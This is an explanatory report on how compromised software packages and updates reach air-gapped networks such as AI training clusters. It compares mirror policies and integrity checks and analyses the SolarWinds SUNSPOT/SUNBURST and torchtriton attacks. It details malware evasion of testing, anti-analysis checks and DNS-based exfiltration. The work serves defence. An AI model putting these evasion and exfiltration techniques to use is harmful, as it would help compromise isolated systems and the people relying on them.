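# Compromised software packages and updates as carriers into air-gapped networks

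## How software enters an isolated network, and what it means to stop an attack

An air-gapped network is a computer network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Files enter only by controlled transfer, such as on a disk that someone carries across or through a device that passes data in one direction. Governments protect classified systems this way, and so do some operators of critical infrastructure. An air gap works well against an intruder who has to reach the system over a network, but much less well against one whose code arrives inside a file that the operators chose to bring in.

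Software supply-chain attacks exploit that opening. The attacker tampers with a program or library that the target already trusts, then waits for the target to install it. Between 2020 and 2026, several such attacks hit widely used software, including libraries common in machine learning. An isolated network with its own private copy of the software could still have been compromised, depending on how its operators make the copy and what the malicious code was meant to do.

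This is becoming a practical matter for AI developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard under which AI companies would train and run their most sensitive models on an air-gapped network. It assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion, and it lists supply-chain compromise among the ways such an adversary could get in.

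### Why an isolated cluster still needs outside software

A training cluster is a large group of servers, fitted with graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, that work together to train an AI model. Its operators rely on software written by others. The servers run Linux, which consists of thousands of separate packages, and the GPUs need drivers. Much of the rest arrives as container images, which are files that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Researchers write the training code using Python libraries such as PyTorch.

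Installation guides show how much software an isolated network has to bring in. NVIDIA publishes one for its GPU Operator, a tool that sets up GPU drivers on clusters managed by Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers. By default, the cluster pulls container images from the internet during installation, and the driver's own container then downloads operating system packages that match the version of Linux on each server. An isolated cluster needs a local substitute for both sources. NVIDIA's sample configuration lists ten components, not counting any Python libraries. AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* follows the same pattern for its own chips, with software downloaded on a connected system, transferred, and served from an internal registry.

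Software has to be brought across the air gap repeatedly, because libraries get security fixes, new chips need new drivers, and researchers want newly released tools.

### The route of one package

Loomdata, a Python library invented for this example, reads training data quickly from disk. Its author keeps the source code in a public repository on GitHub, a code-hosting site. When version 2.4 is ready, the author marks that state of the code as a release.

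The release starts the build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into the files users install. For a Python library, these files are usually a source distribution, which is an archive of the source, and one or more "wheels", which are prebuilt archives that an installer only has to unpack. Few people who install a wheel compare it with the repository. Code that is added during the build can therefore reach users without appearing in the source that reviewers read, as happened with the SolarWinds Orion update in 2020.

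Next, the pipeline uploads the files to a package index, a server that lists and serves packages by name and version. The main one for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI). The uploader must prove it is allowed to publish. One way is with an API token, a long-lived secret that works for whoever holds it. A newer way is Trusted Publishing, in which the project's owner authorises an automated system to upload on the project's behalf, as snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains. That system uses short-lived credentials, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one.

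Once the upload finishes, anyone can install the new version within seconds. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) contrasts this with Linux distributions, which separate publishing from distribution. On Debian, for example, a new version first enters a section named "unstable" and moves to "testing" after 2 to 10 days, while the stable edition gets updates through a separate release process. PyPI has no such delay. It gains some 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and relies on volunteers and outside researchers to scan for and report malware after publication. An isolated cluster takes in both Linux distribution packages and Python packages, and the Python packages have usually had less scrutiny by the time they arrive.

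The cluster's operators download loomdata and every library it depends on to a staging host, the internet-connected machine where they collect and check software before transfer. Operators usually fix the complete list of packages there in a lock file, which records exact versions and their fingerprints, so that machines inside the network never try to install a package that nobody carried over.

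The staging host is itself exposed. According to pip's *Secure installs*, the standard Python installer by default does not check for remote tampering and runs arbitrary code from the packages it handles. A malicious package that operators test-install on the internet-connected staging host can steal any passwords or keys on that machine, even if the package never crosses the gap.

Operators may then bring the software into the network on removable media such as a USB drive, as in Posit's *Air-Gapped Package Manager*, or through a one-way diode, hardware that lets data in and cannot carry anything back. Some use a cross-domain system, a guarded gateway between networks of different sensitivity. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* describes an intake process that scans each file for malware, validates its type and origin, and requires two people where the rules demand it.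 According to Sonatype, this process does not establish what the software is made of. Sonatype sells a product that does, so its account calls for some caution, but the basic limitation is real. A scanner that looks for known malware will pass a harmful function that nobody has seen before.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a physically separate staging area at this point. Nothing leaves it until automated screening clears it, and anything flagged goes to human review. They concede that detecting adversarial content, including malicious patterns in code, remains an open research problem, and that the best available defences fall short against sophisticated attackers.

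Inside the network, an administrator loads the files onto a local server, and an engineer installs the package from that server with the usual command. If the package is a source distribution, some of its code can run during installation. The rest runs when a training script imports the library.

### An air-gapped mirror and a connected proxy

Engineers use "mirror" for two arrangements that differ considerably in security. An air-gapped mirror is a copy of a software repository kept inside an isolated network and updated only by controlled transfers. A connected proxy is a package server that fetches files from the internet on request and typically caches them for later requests.

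velodex's *Serve a restricted or air-gapped network*, a manual page for a small package server, describes both. In the proxy arrangement the server sits on one host with permission to reach the internet, and every other machine installs through it without a route of its own. For a true air gap, the operator fills the server's store on a connected network, makes a backup, carries the backup across, and serves it in an offline mode that never tries the outside source. A request for a package that nobody carried over simply fails.

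A proxy and an air-gapped mirror behave differently under attack, though installing a package feels much the same to the engineer with either one. A proxy can deliver a malicious version minutes after its upload if somebody inside requests the latest release, while an air-gapped mirror can deliver it only if a transfer has already brought it in. The proxy also keeps a live path to the outside, which malicious code can try to use for a callback, meaning a connection to its operator to send data out or fetch instructions.

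Isolation also delays the removal of malicious packages. When PyPI withdraws a malicious release, connected users can no longer download it, but the copy inside an isolated network remains until someone brings in word of the withdrawal. Sonatype estimates this delay at days for a site with weekly transfers and a quarter of a year for one that treats transfers as exceptional events. An air-gapped mirror is therefore less likely to pick up a malicious version that was public for only a few hours, but if it does, it may keep serving that version for much longer.

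The label "air-gapped" is a poor guide to which arrangement a site has. One of NVIDIA's "full air-gapped" configurations includes an HTTP proxy, though it leads to a local package repository, not the internet. IBM's *GPU node settings* describes an "air-gapped" cluster that receives files in its storage from a jump host with access to both the internet and the internal network. On the strict definition this cluster has no air gap, because the jump host is a network path between the two, however carefully it is guarded.

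### What hashes, signatures, attestations and reproducible builds prove

Operators have four main technical checks for files entering an isolated network. All four are useful, but people routinely overestimate what they can show.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same hash. Hash pinning means accepting a file only if its hash equals one recorded earlier. A match proves that the file is the same as the one recorded, but not that the recorded file was clean, so an operator who records the hash of a poisoned release will accept that release. PyPI supplies a hash alongside each download, but pip uses it only to protect against corruption in transit, since an attacker who can change the file on the server may be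 able to change the hash too. The operator therefore has to keep the pinned hash in their own records.

A digital signature adds evidence of who signed a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these contents, but not that the signer was honest or authorized to use the key, or that the file was clean when it was signed. Operators can also turn signature checking off. NVIDIA's sample configuration for a local CentOS repository contains the line "gpgcheck=0", which makes the package manager skip signature checks for packages from that repository. If a cluster uses the example unchanged, anyone who can modify the repository can change the software its servers run.

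An attestation is a signed statement of which source and build pipeline produced a file. PyPI (2024) introduced attestations in November 2024, after dropping an older style of signature. The pipeline generates a short-lived key pair and proves its identity to an outside certificate authority, which issues a certificate tying the public key to that identity. The pipeline then signs the release with the private key, and a public log records the signing. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, the basic attestation guards against changes after the build, for instance while a file sits on a mirror, and lets users notice when a project's releases start to come from a different publisher. It does not show whether the publisher is trustworthy, or whether someone added malicious code before or during the build. Attestations that cover tampering before the build exist, but they need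 specialised build processes and are rarer.

A reproducible build gives identical output from identical source, so others can check a published file by repeating the build. If several independent parties get the same bytes, the file was very probably built from that source with nothing added along the way. The check can fail if they all use the same compromised compiler. It also can't detect malicious code in the source itself, because every honest rebuild will reproduce it.

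### Four policies for a mirror

A mirror accepts any software its operators' rules allow. Four basic policies, called A to D from here on, cover most of the possibilities.

| Policy | What enters | What has to go right to keep malware out |
|---|---|---|
| A. Copy everything automatically | Every file in the outside repository at the time of the copy | The index withdraws the malicious version before the copy runs |
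| B. Approved versions, pinned hashes | Only files on a list, with matching hashes | The person who approves a version picks a clean one |
| C. Admission delay | Only versions that have been public for a set number of days | Somebody outside finds the malware within the delay |
| D. Rebuild from reviewed source | Only files that the operators built themselves | The reviewer catches anything malicious in the source, and the operators' own build pipeline is clean |

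Policy A takes the least thought. Bandersnatch, a mirroring program for PyPI, reads the index's metadata to find out which files exist, then downloads them. A complete copy takes up tens of terabytes, almost all of which, according to velodex's manual, nobody on the network will ever install. Many sites therefore copy only part of a repository, an option described in Anaconda's *Mirroring channels and packages*. A partial copy that automatically picks up new versions of its chosen packages still follows policy A for those packages.

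Under policy B, a new release does not get in just because it is new. Pip's hash-checking mode enforces this by requiring a recorded hash for every package and every dependency, because an attacker could otherwise come in through one that lacks a hash. The policy is weakest during updates, when someone has to approve a release such as loomdata 2.5. If that person checks the version number and a scan result but does not read the code, the approval adds little protection.

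Policy C has spread quickly, usually under the name "dependency cooldown". Woodruff (2025) argued for it in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the exposure window (the time during which users could get the malicious version from its trusted source) was under a week. The three major Python installers, pip, uv and Poetry, now support a delay. PyPI gives three days as an example, and Snyk, a security company, delays its automatic upgrades by 21 days.

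A delay has to start when the file becomes public, but some tools use the wrong date. For one type of package, the update tool Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day rule. A slow transfer schedule is no substitute for a delay, because a site that refreshes its mirror once a month can still copy a file that is an hour old. A delay also holds back security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and operators need a way to let an urgent patch through.

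*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a more basic objection, that waiting to install works only because other people install first and get hacked. This is partly right, though researchers also catch some malicious code by scanning new uploads, which requires no victims. But if an attacker writes code that activates only on one company's cluster, early adopters will not be harmed and scanners may not notice it. If scanners miss it, waiting a week will reveal no more than waiting an hour.

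Policy D is the most demanding. Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* places rebuilding at the highest of four levels, intended for threats from the most sophisticated adversaries. In the same framework, Microsoft recommends rebuilding for business-critical components and anything that feeds high-value systems, because it removes the risk that someone altered a package during its original build. Reviewing the source matters as much as rebuilding it, because compiling malicious source code on a trusted machine still produces a malicious program. The operators also have to build every dependency, using compilers that themselves came from outside.

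A site can combine these methods. It might require approval, pinned hashes and a two-week delay for ordinary libraries (B with C), and rebuild the few components that run next to the model (D). Or it might copy everything that is more than ten days old (A with C).

### Admission, execution and effect

"Would the mirror have stopped it?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

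Admission is whether the malicious file would have entered the isolated network, which can depend on the mirror policy. Execution is whether the code would have run once inside, assuming people there used the package normally. It might not run, for example, because it targets a different operating system or because nobody installs that version. Effect is whether the code would have achieved the attacker's aim.

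Suppose a thief steals the loomdata author's API token and uploads version 2.4.1. The new version does everything that 2.4 did, but it also contains a payload, the part of malicious code that does the harm. When the package is imported, the payload collects any passwords and access keys it can find and sends them to a server on the internet. An isolated cluster under policy A copies the file that night, so the attack passes the test of admission. The attack reaches execution the next morning, when an engineer installs the update and starts a training run, and the payload runs with all of the engineer's permissions. It finds some keys and tries to connect to the thief's server, but fails because the cluster has no route to the internet. The training run continues, and the thief receives no keys.

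The theft failed because the malicious file had no network path to the outside, and it would have failed for that reason under any of the four policies. The mirror did nothing to stop it and delivered the file on schedule. If the thief had instead written 2.4.1 to delete the cluster's saved copies of the half-trained model, the file would have needed no callback, and the attack would have succeeded once the file was admitted and run in the same way.

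A package can also run in one part of a site and not in another. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, the machines with direct access to the most sensitive models run only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature. The wider isolated network lets researchers, and AI models doing research, run code without full human review, in confined environments with limited privileges. A copy of loomdata 2.4.1 could run in that wider network on its first day, but it would run on the machines with direct access only if the tests there missed the payload and someone signed it.

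## SolarWinds Orion, 2020: a signed vendor update altered while it was being built

Orion, a commercial product from the Texas software company SolarWinds, lets administrators monitor the devices and applications on their network from one place. In early 2020, attackers added a backdoor to it (hidden code that lets an outsider control the machine it runs on). They did this without changing the source code that SolarWinds' developers worked on. SolarWinds itself built the tampered software, signed it, and released it as an ordinary update.

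The security company FireEye disclosed the operation on 13 December 2020 in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. It later attributed the operation to APT29, a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence. Malware called SUNSPOT inserted a backdoor, SUNBURST, into Orion during the build, and customers installed the backdoor with the update.

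### How SUNSPOT changed the build

Nobody has established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds. The company's best guesses are an unknown flaw in another vendor's product, password guessing, or a phishing message. SolarWinds found evidence that the attackers had been inside its systems for at least nine months before October 2019. According to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, that month's release of Orion appears to contain changes meant only to test whether the attackers could insert code into a build.

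The attackers compiled the working version of SUNSPOT on 20 February 2020. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, recovered a copy from a build server. Its report, *SUNSPOT*, describes how the malware worked.

A scheduled task started SUNSPOT whenever the build server booted. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked the running programs for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that compiled Orion. When it found a copy running, it read that program's memory to see which project was being compiled. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained SUNBURST, and the compiler read the replacement. As soon as the compiler finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted its backup copy, so a developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen the original code.

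Much of the rest of SUNSPOT's design was meant to avoid build errors, because a failed build would have sent developers looking for the cause. It swapped the file only if the original's hash matched an expected value, so it would have left the file alone if SolarWinds had edited it. The inserted code turned off compiler warnings around itself. The attackers also included a way to stop SUNSPOT cleanly, since killing it partway through could have left half-altered source code on the disk.

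The attackers added only a few lines to Orion's own code, in a routine that already ran regularly. These lines started the backdoor in the background and discarded any errors it caused. The backdoor itself was roughly 4,000 lines long, according to *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll* (Pearce, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2021).

### Why the signature was valid

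The build compiled the altered source into a library that Orion loads as a plugin. SolarWinds signed the first known malicious copy on 24 March 2020. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, later examined that copy. Its *Malware Analysis Report* lists a certificate Symantec had issued to SolarWinds and gives the signature check's result as "Signature verified".

SolarWinds signed its libraries after compiling them, and by then the backdoor was already inside, so the attackers did not have to steal the signing key. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds.

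Checking the hash of a tampered Orion update in the spring of 2020 would not have revealed the tampering either, because SolarWinds could only compute its hashes from the tampered file. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), a white paper on the company's response, still says that a match with the published hash gives "a very high degree of confidence" that nobody has tampered with a file.

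An attestation from the build pipeline would probably have been misleading too. It would have listed SolarWinds' clean source repository as the file's origin, because the pipeline had no record of the swap.

SolarWinds reported in its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors dated 14 December, that updates released between March and June 2020 contained the backdoor. The attackers removed their code from the build environment in June, so later releases were clean. SolarWinds learned of the attack only on 12 December.

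### What SUNBURST did on a customer's server

When a customer installed the update, Orion loaded the library as usual and ran the altered routine. SUNBURST then performed a series of checks, which Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020) describe in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*.

The malicious code first checked that it was running inside Orion's plugin loader. If another program had loaded the library, such as a malware analysis tool, the code stopped.

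SUNBURST then checked when the library file was last written and did nothing further until the file had reached an age chosen at random between 12 and 14 days. One of Orion's regular background jobs kept calling the code, which let SUNBURST repeat the check. SUNBURST also read a setting in Orion's configuration file where the attackers could record that they had permanently disabled it.

SUNBURST next checked the server's Windows domain, a group of computers that an organisation manages centrally, with shared user accounts. It stopped if the server did not belong to a domain, or if the domain's name contained "test", "solarwinds" or any of 13 other strings, such as "lab.local". Eckels and his co-authors suspect that these strings identified SolarWinds' internal domains, where the company's own developers might have noticed the backdoor.

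SUNBURST also searched for more than 100 programs that could expose it, including debuggers and Wireshark, which records network traffic. If any of these was running, it stopped and tried again later. For Windows Defender, CrowdStrike's software and several other security products, it tried to change a Windows setting so that the product would not start after the next reboot.

The remaining test checked for an internet connection by looking up api.solarwinds.com, a genuine SolarWinds address. If the lookup failed, SUNBURST stopped and retried at a random later time. It contacted the attackers only if the lookup succeeded.

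SUNBURST communicated with the attackers through DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses. It looked up long, random-looking names ending in avsvmcloud.com, a domain whose DNS server the attackers ran, so they received each lookup and chose the reply. Each name carried data, including an identifier for the infected server and, in encoded form, the name of the victim's Windows domain. The address sent back was a command. Some ranges of addresses meant that SUNBURST should continue making lookups, others meant that it should stop permanently, and a few marked the server for closer attention. The last part of the address set the wait before the next lookup, from half an hour to about a month.

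Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* decodes a July 2020 exchange with a customer that the attackers decided not to pursue. The customer's server first sent the name of its domain. About an hour later, it reported that the security product Carbon Black was running. It then checked in once a day with no new information, and on the third day it received the command to stop.

When the attackers wanted to pursue a customer, they sent SUNBURST the name of a second server in a DNS answer. SUNBURST then communicated with that server through web traffic disguised as the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds. The attackers could use this channel to run programs, read and change system settings, write and delete files, and reboot the machine. In at least one case they installed another tool, which FireEye named TEARDROP, to load a version of Cobalt Strike, a commercial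 program for simulating intrusions. FireEye found that the attackers routinely removed their backdoors once they had legitimate credentials for remote access.

### From 18,000 downloads to fewer than 100 victims

SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers in December 2020 and estimated that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected version. News reports often gave 18,000 as the number of organisations hacked. The company later explained that the figure came from download records. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others installed it only on servers without internet access.

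SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers were actually hacked through SUNBURST, less than one for every 180 downloads. The company had an interest in a low number and based its estimate on a sample of DNS data, but other evidence also points to a small, selected group. Netresec independently identified 23 targeted organisations from SUNBURST's DNS queries, a minimum because the records were incomplete. CyberScoop reported at least nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies as victims of the wider campaign, which also used other vendors' software.

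### Would it have worked against an isolated network?

If the operators of an isolated training cluster had used Orion to monitor their network, the software would have run on a Windows management server, not on the Linux machines that do the training. That server would still have been a valuable foothold, because monitoring software often stores passwords for the equipment it monitors.

The update would have passed both policy A, under which the mirror copies everything automatically, and policy B, which requires approval and a pinned hash. The approver would have seen a signed update from an established vendor, with a matching hash. A malware scan at the border would very likely have passed it too. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) wrote that network defenders had no known indicators of the attack while it was going on.

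Policy C, the admission delay, would have failed. FireEye exposed the backdoor 264 days after SolarWinds signed the first malicious file, so even the 21-day delay that Snyk uses would have been far too short.

In principle, only policy D could have kept SUNBURST out. SolarWinds' source repository was clean, so anyone who rebuilt Orion from it on an uncompromised machine would have got a clean library. But SolarWinds' customers did not have the source, so a site that applied policy D strictly could not have used Orion at all. That may be acceptable for a monitoring tool, since there are open-source alternatives. An AI developer would find it much harder to do without NVIDIA's GPU drivers, and NVIDIA does not publish their full source either. Most sites would therefore have to make exceptions to policy D, and a compromised vendor's software could get in through any of them.

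According to SolarWinds, some customers installed the malicious update on servers without internet access. Those servers were not necessarily on air-gapped networks, but the lack of an internet connection did not keep the update out.

Under policies A to C, Orion would have loaded the library, and SUNBURST would have run its checks for as long as the software stayed installed.

Once inside a network with no route to the internet, SUNBURST could have done very little. Its lookup of api.solarwinds.com would have gotten no answer, so it would never have contacted the attackers, and it had no built-in instructions for stealing or destroying anything. CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware". It had also seen networks where such a firewall blocked SUNBURST's connection attempts and no further intrusion followed. This is better evidence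 than an analysis of the code alone, since it comes from real victims and from an agency with no product to defend. Blocking these connections would also have caused most Orion customers little disruption. According to Wyden, SolarWinds' chief executive had told his office that Orion servers had no need to connect to unknown servers on the internet.

SUNBURST might still have harmed an isolated server. Published analyses disagree about whether it tested for connectivity before searching for security products, as Pearce says, or afterward, as FireEye says. The code printed in CISA's report supports FireEye, because it shows SUNBURST looking for security products and trying to disable them before it looks up the SolarWinds address. If that order is right, an Orion server with no connection could have lost its antivirus protection at the next reboot. The attackers would have gained nothing from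 this directly, but other malware on the same machine would have been harder to detect.

The protection also depends on whether "no route out" includes DNS. Many organisations stop their servers from browsing the web but let an internal DNS server forward queries to the internet. SUNBURST used the computer's normal DNS settings, so on such a network its queries could still have reached the attackers, carrying the name of the victim's domain, and the answers could have carried commands back. Only the later stage, which used web traffic, would have failed. The same could happen at a site with a connected proxy if its machines can look up outside names. A network with a strict air gap does not have this leak.

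SUNBURST needed a connection because its makers had to choose their victims and get data out. CISA judged that their main aims were to read sensitive but unclassified communications and to find further supply chains to compromise. However, SUNSPOT could have inserted other code into the same file. With a payload that needs no callback, the same signed update could have damaged an isolated network.

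### Would two weeks of offline testing have revealed it?

Cautious operators test an update on a separate machine before putting it into service. SUNBURST's waiting period would have used up nearly all of a two-week trial, and most of the malware's other checks would also have made it harder to detect in testing.

| SUNBURST continued only if | Working server on an isolated network | Offline test machine |
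|---|---|---|
| Orion's plugin loader was running it | Yes | Yes, if the testers ran the whole of Orion |
| The file was 12 to 14 days old | Yes, after two weeks | Only at the very end of the trial |
| The server belonged to a Windows domain without a suspicious name | Usually | Often not, since test machines may stand alone or have "test" in the domain name |
| No listed analysis tools were running | Usually | Not if the testers ran Wireshark or a debugger on the machine |
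| It could look up api.solarwinds.com | No | No |

A longer trial would not have solved the problem, because SUNBURST would still have been stopping at the connectivity test after a month offline. The visible traces would have been failed lookups of SolarWinds' own address, which hardly look suspicious from a SolarWinds product, and perhaps a changed setting for a security service. Pearce notes that the connectivity test kept SUNBURST from making DNS requests that might raise an alarm on an air-gapped network. A lack of internet access therefore protects a working server from SUNBURST but also makes a test less likely to find it.

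A better test would have imitated a connected company network, with an ordinary domain name and a simulated internet that included a DNS server to resolve outside names. The testers would have had to run that server on a different machine, because FakeNet and FakeDNS, two programs for simulating internet services, were on SUNBURST's list. They would also have had to keep the server from returning addresses in the usual private ranges, such as those starting with 10 or 192.168, because SUNBURST treated these as a command to shut down permanently. They could have skipped the two-week wait by setting the clock forward. The DNS log would eventually have shown an Orion server looking up strange names under avsvmcloud.com, though someone would still have had to notice them.

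SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases from before the disclosure that may have involved the SUNBURST backdoor. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the backdoor.

Inspecting the file without running it would have avoided all of SUNBURST's checks. Orion's libraries are written for Microsoft's .NET platform, and a decompiler can turn them back into fairly readable source code. CrowdStrike published some of SUNBURST's code beside a decompiled version, and the two are almost identical. A reviewer who compared the March 2020 library with the previous release would have found thousands of new lines, including code to search for security products and disable them. But a reviewer would need a reason to spend days on one library in a large commercial update, and the attackers had named the new code to look like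 part of Orion's usage reporting.

### Building the software twice and comparing the results

SolarWinds' main remedy was to build its software more than once, in separate environments, and compare the results. The first version of this came with the Orion release of 25 January 2021, when the company began tracing each compiled file back to its source files and comparing their hashes with those of the official copies. This was aimed at SUNSPOT, which had given the compiler a file that did not match the repository. The check has to cover the files the compiler read, because SUNSPOT had put the original back by the end of the build and a later check of the source folder would have found nothing.

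The company also introduced a new build system, which produced its first releases in July 2021. Developers use a standard pipeline, and a separate validation pipeline then repeats the build. The validation pipeline has no internet access, and very few employees can enter it. Both pipelines sign a record of every step, and SolarWinds checks whether the same source has produced the same files in both. If SUNSPOT were present only in the standard pipeline, the validation pipeline would produce a library without the backdoor, and the hashes would differ. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to break into both pipelines and make the same change in each.

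A third environment runs security checks. The company's accounts vary on whether it also builds the software, but according to SolarWinds' *Secure by Design*, no single person has access to all three. The system also creates build machines for each task and destroys them afterwards, which would make it harder for a tool like SUNSPOT to remain on a server for months.

The comparison works only if the builds are reproducible, and many ordinary builds are not. For example, a compiler may write the current time into its output, so that two builds a minute apart have different hashes even though nobody has interfered. In its white paper, SolarWinds reported that it could remove such differences from its Java software, but that Microsoft was still working on an equivalent for .NET, the platform Orion uses. The company also could not make its Windows installers reproducible. It compares the program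 files inside them instead, arguing in the case of one Java product that these contain all the code that runs. But a Windows installer can run its own commands during installation, so an attacker who tampered only with the packaging step might still get past the comparison.

Like any reproducible-build check, parallel builds also miss malicious code that is already in the source. They would have missed SUNBURST if the attackers had put it into SolarWinds' repository, and they would miss a malicious source archive from outside, as in the xz-utils attack of 2024. SolarWinds acknowledges that a compromised third-party component is a different kind of attack, and it relies on other measures against it, such as scanning outside components before they enter a build. For its own source code, it relies on peer review. Parallel builds may therefore push attackers towards the source, where other developers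 at least have a chance of noticing the changes.

Customers of a closed-source product cannot repeat this comparison. They receive a signed installer, as they did in 2020, and have to trust that SolarWinds built it more than once and would have stopped the release if the results had differed.

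## torchtriton, 2022: a public package that took the name of a PyTorch dependency

In December 2022, an attacker got malware installed alongside PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training AI models, without breaking into PyTorch's systems. PyTorch's experimental releases depended on a library called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package index. Nobody had claimed that name on the public index PyPI, so the attacker registered it there and uploaded a malicious package. Unlike the malicious Orion update, which customers received from the vendor itself, this package reached some PyTorch users without ever passing through PyTorch.

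### Dependency confusion

This kind of attack is called dependency confusion. The security researcher Alex Birsan brought it to wide attention in February 2021. Many companies write libraries for their own use, keep them on a private package index, and refer to them in their code only by name. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains, an attacker who learns such a name can publish a package with the same name and a higher version number on the public index. The company's tools may then install the attacker's package instead of the internal one.

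Birsan got into the internal systems of more than 35 companies this way, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal, according to MacRumors' *Researcher breaches systems of over 35 companies* (2021). He used PyPI and its equivalents for JavaScript and Ruby, and companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, pointed out the danger for Python users. If they add a private index with pip's --extra-index-url option, pip checks both that index and PyPI and installs the highest version it finds on either. PyTorch's installation command for its experimental releases still used this option 22 months later.

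### How pip chose between PyTorch's index and PyPI

Besides stable releases, PyTorch publishes "nightly" builds, which it compiles automatically from the latest code. In 2022 the nightly builds for Linux required torchtriton, PyTorch's packaged copy of Triton, a language and compiler for writing GPU code. PyTorch served these files from its own index, partly because some were too large for PyPI. That index was meant to be used with PyPI, and pip's --extra-index-url option adds an index while still searching PyPI.

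According to pip's documentation, no package location has priority over another. Pip collects the matching files from every index it is configured to use and selects the best one by version number. If two indexes offer the same version, pip treats the copies as interchangeable. PyTorch's statement on the incident (2022) therefore incorrectly explained that pip had installed the malicious package "since the PyPI index takes precedence", and many news reports repeated this explanation.

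PyTorch's build numbering affects the comparison. Anaconda's *torchtriton* page lists PyTorch's builds for conda, another package manager, with numbers such as 2.0.0+d54c04abe2. The part after the plus sign is a "local version label", which here identifies the exact state of the source code. A version with a label ranks just above the same version without one, and PyPI does not accept labelled versions (Sarahan, 2024, *PEP 766*). If PyTorch's index offered 2.0.0+d54c04abe2 and the requirement accepted any version, pip would have chosen as follows.

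| Version on PyPI | Pip installs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0 | PyTorch's file | 2.0.0 is higher than 1.0.0 |
| 2.0.0 | PyTorch's file | The label breaks the tie |
| 3.0.0 | The file from PyPI | 3.0.0 is higher than any build of 2.0.0 |

LinuxSecurity identifies the malicious version as 3.0.0, which fits pip's documented rule. PyTorch's remedy is further evidence that PyPI has no automatic precedence. *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*, by adamcysec, reports that PyTorch renamed the library pytorch-triton and registered an empty package under that name on PyPI, as version 0.0.1. If PyPI took precedence, pip would have installed the empty package, leaving PyTorch's nightly builds without their compiler.

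Safety CLI's *Torchtriton* page lists two versions on PyPI, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0, and dates the second to 30 December. PyTorch warned everyone who had installed a nightly build since 25 December, but pip should have preferred PyTorch's labelled builds to a plain 2.0.0. Either a higher version was available earlier than the page suggests, or pip started to prefer the malicious package later than PyTorch's warning implies. The five days from 25 to 30 December are best read as an upper limit on the exposure window.

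The attack also depended on a loose version requirement. If a nightly build had required exactly torchtriton 2.0.0+d54c04abe2, no file on PyPI could have matched, because PyPI would have rejected an upload with the "+d54c04abe2" label.

### What the malicious package did

The fake torchtriton was a copy of the real library with one addition, a compiled Linux program named "triton". The program ran when code imported the triton package, not when the package was installed. PyTorch added that importing triton requires explicit code and is not PyTorch's default behaviour. This offers limited reassurance, because a major reason to try the nightly builds at the time was torch.compile, a new feature that can use Triton to speed up models.

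The program collected the machine's name, the user's name, the current folder, the addresses of the machine's DNS servers, and all environment variables. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys for cloud services. It then read several files:

- the system's lists of known hosts and user accounts
- the user's settings for Git, the tool that tracks changes to source code
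- everything in the folder that holds SSH keys, which let the user log in to other machines
- the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory

The torchtriton package skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more. This limit excluded model weights and most datasets but not SSH keys, which are a few thousand bytes at most.

The program sent the data out through DNS lookups, as SUNBURST had done with its victims' domain names, but in much larger quantities. According to *PyTorch*, Ducklin's malware analysis for the security company Sophos, the program compressed and encrypted the data, then converted the result into letters and digits. It cut this text into pieces and put each piece in front of h4ck.cfd, a domain registered on 21 December. Unlike SUNBURST, the program did not need a useful answer to its lookups.

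Sending data through DNS lookups is slow. Each part of a DNS name can hold at most 63 characters, or about 47 bytes in this encoding, so an incompressible file just under the size limit would have needed more than 2,000 parts. Ducklin suspects that the attacker limited the size and number of files to avoid a conspicuous flood of lookups. The encryption gave victims little protection from third parties, because every copy of the program used the same encryption key and anyone could extract it. A network operator on the route could also have read the stolen keys.

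Edge Infrastructure Review's *Machine learning framework PyTorch faces supply chain attack over the holiday season* reports 2,386 downloads. The number of victims is unknown and probably lower, because mirrors and security scanners also download packages, and some people who installed this one will never have imported it.

### The claim of harmless research

According to its PyPI page, the package was "not the real torchtriton package" and was meant to discover dependency confusion vulnerabilities. Security Affairs' *PyTorch confusion attack* reports that the people behind h4ck.cfd also described themselves as researchers. A participant who answered questions about the incident on PyTorch's forum advised against trusting the description.

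That advice seems right. A researcher can prove that a machine is vulnerable by collecting its name and perhaps the user's name, without taking private keys or a thousand personal files. The program also stored the name h4ck.cfd in scrambled form, so a simple search of the file would not have found it. Even if the uploader meant no harm, a stranger had the victims' keys, so the victims had to replace them.

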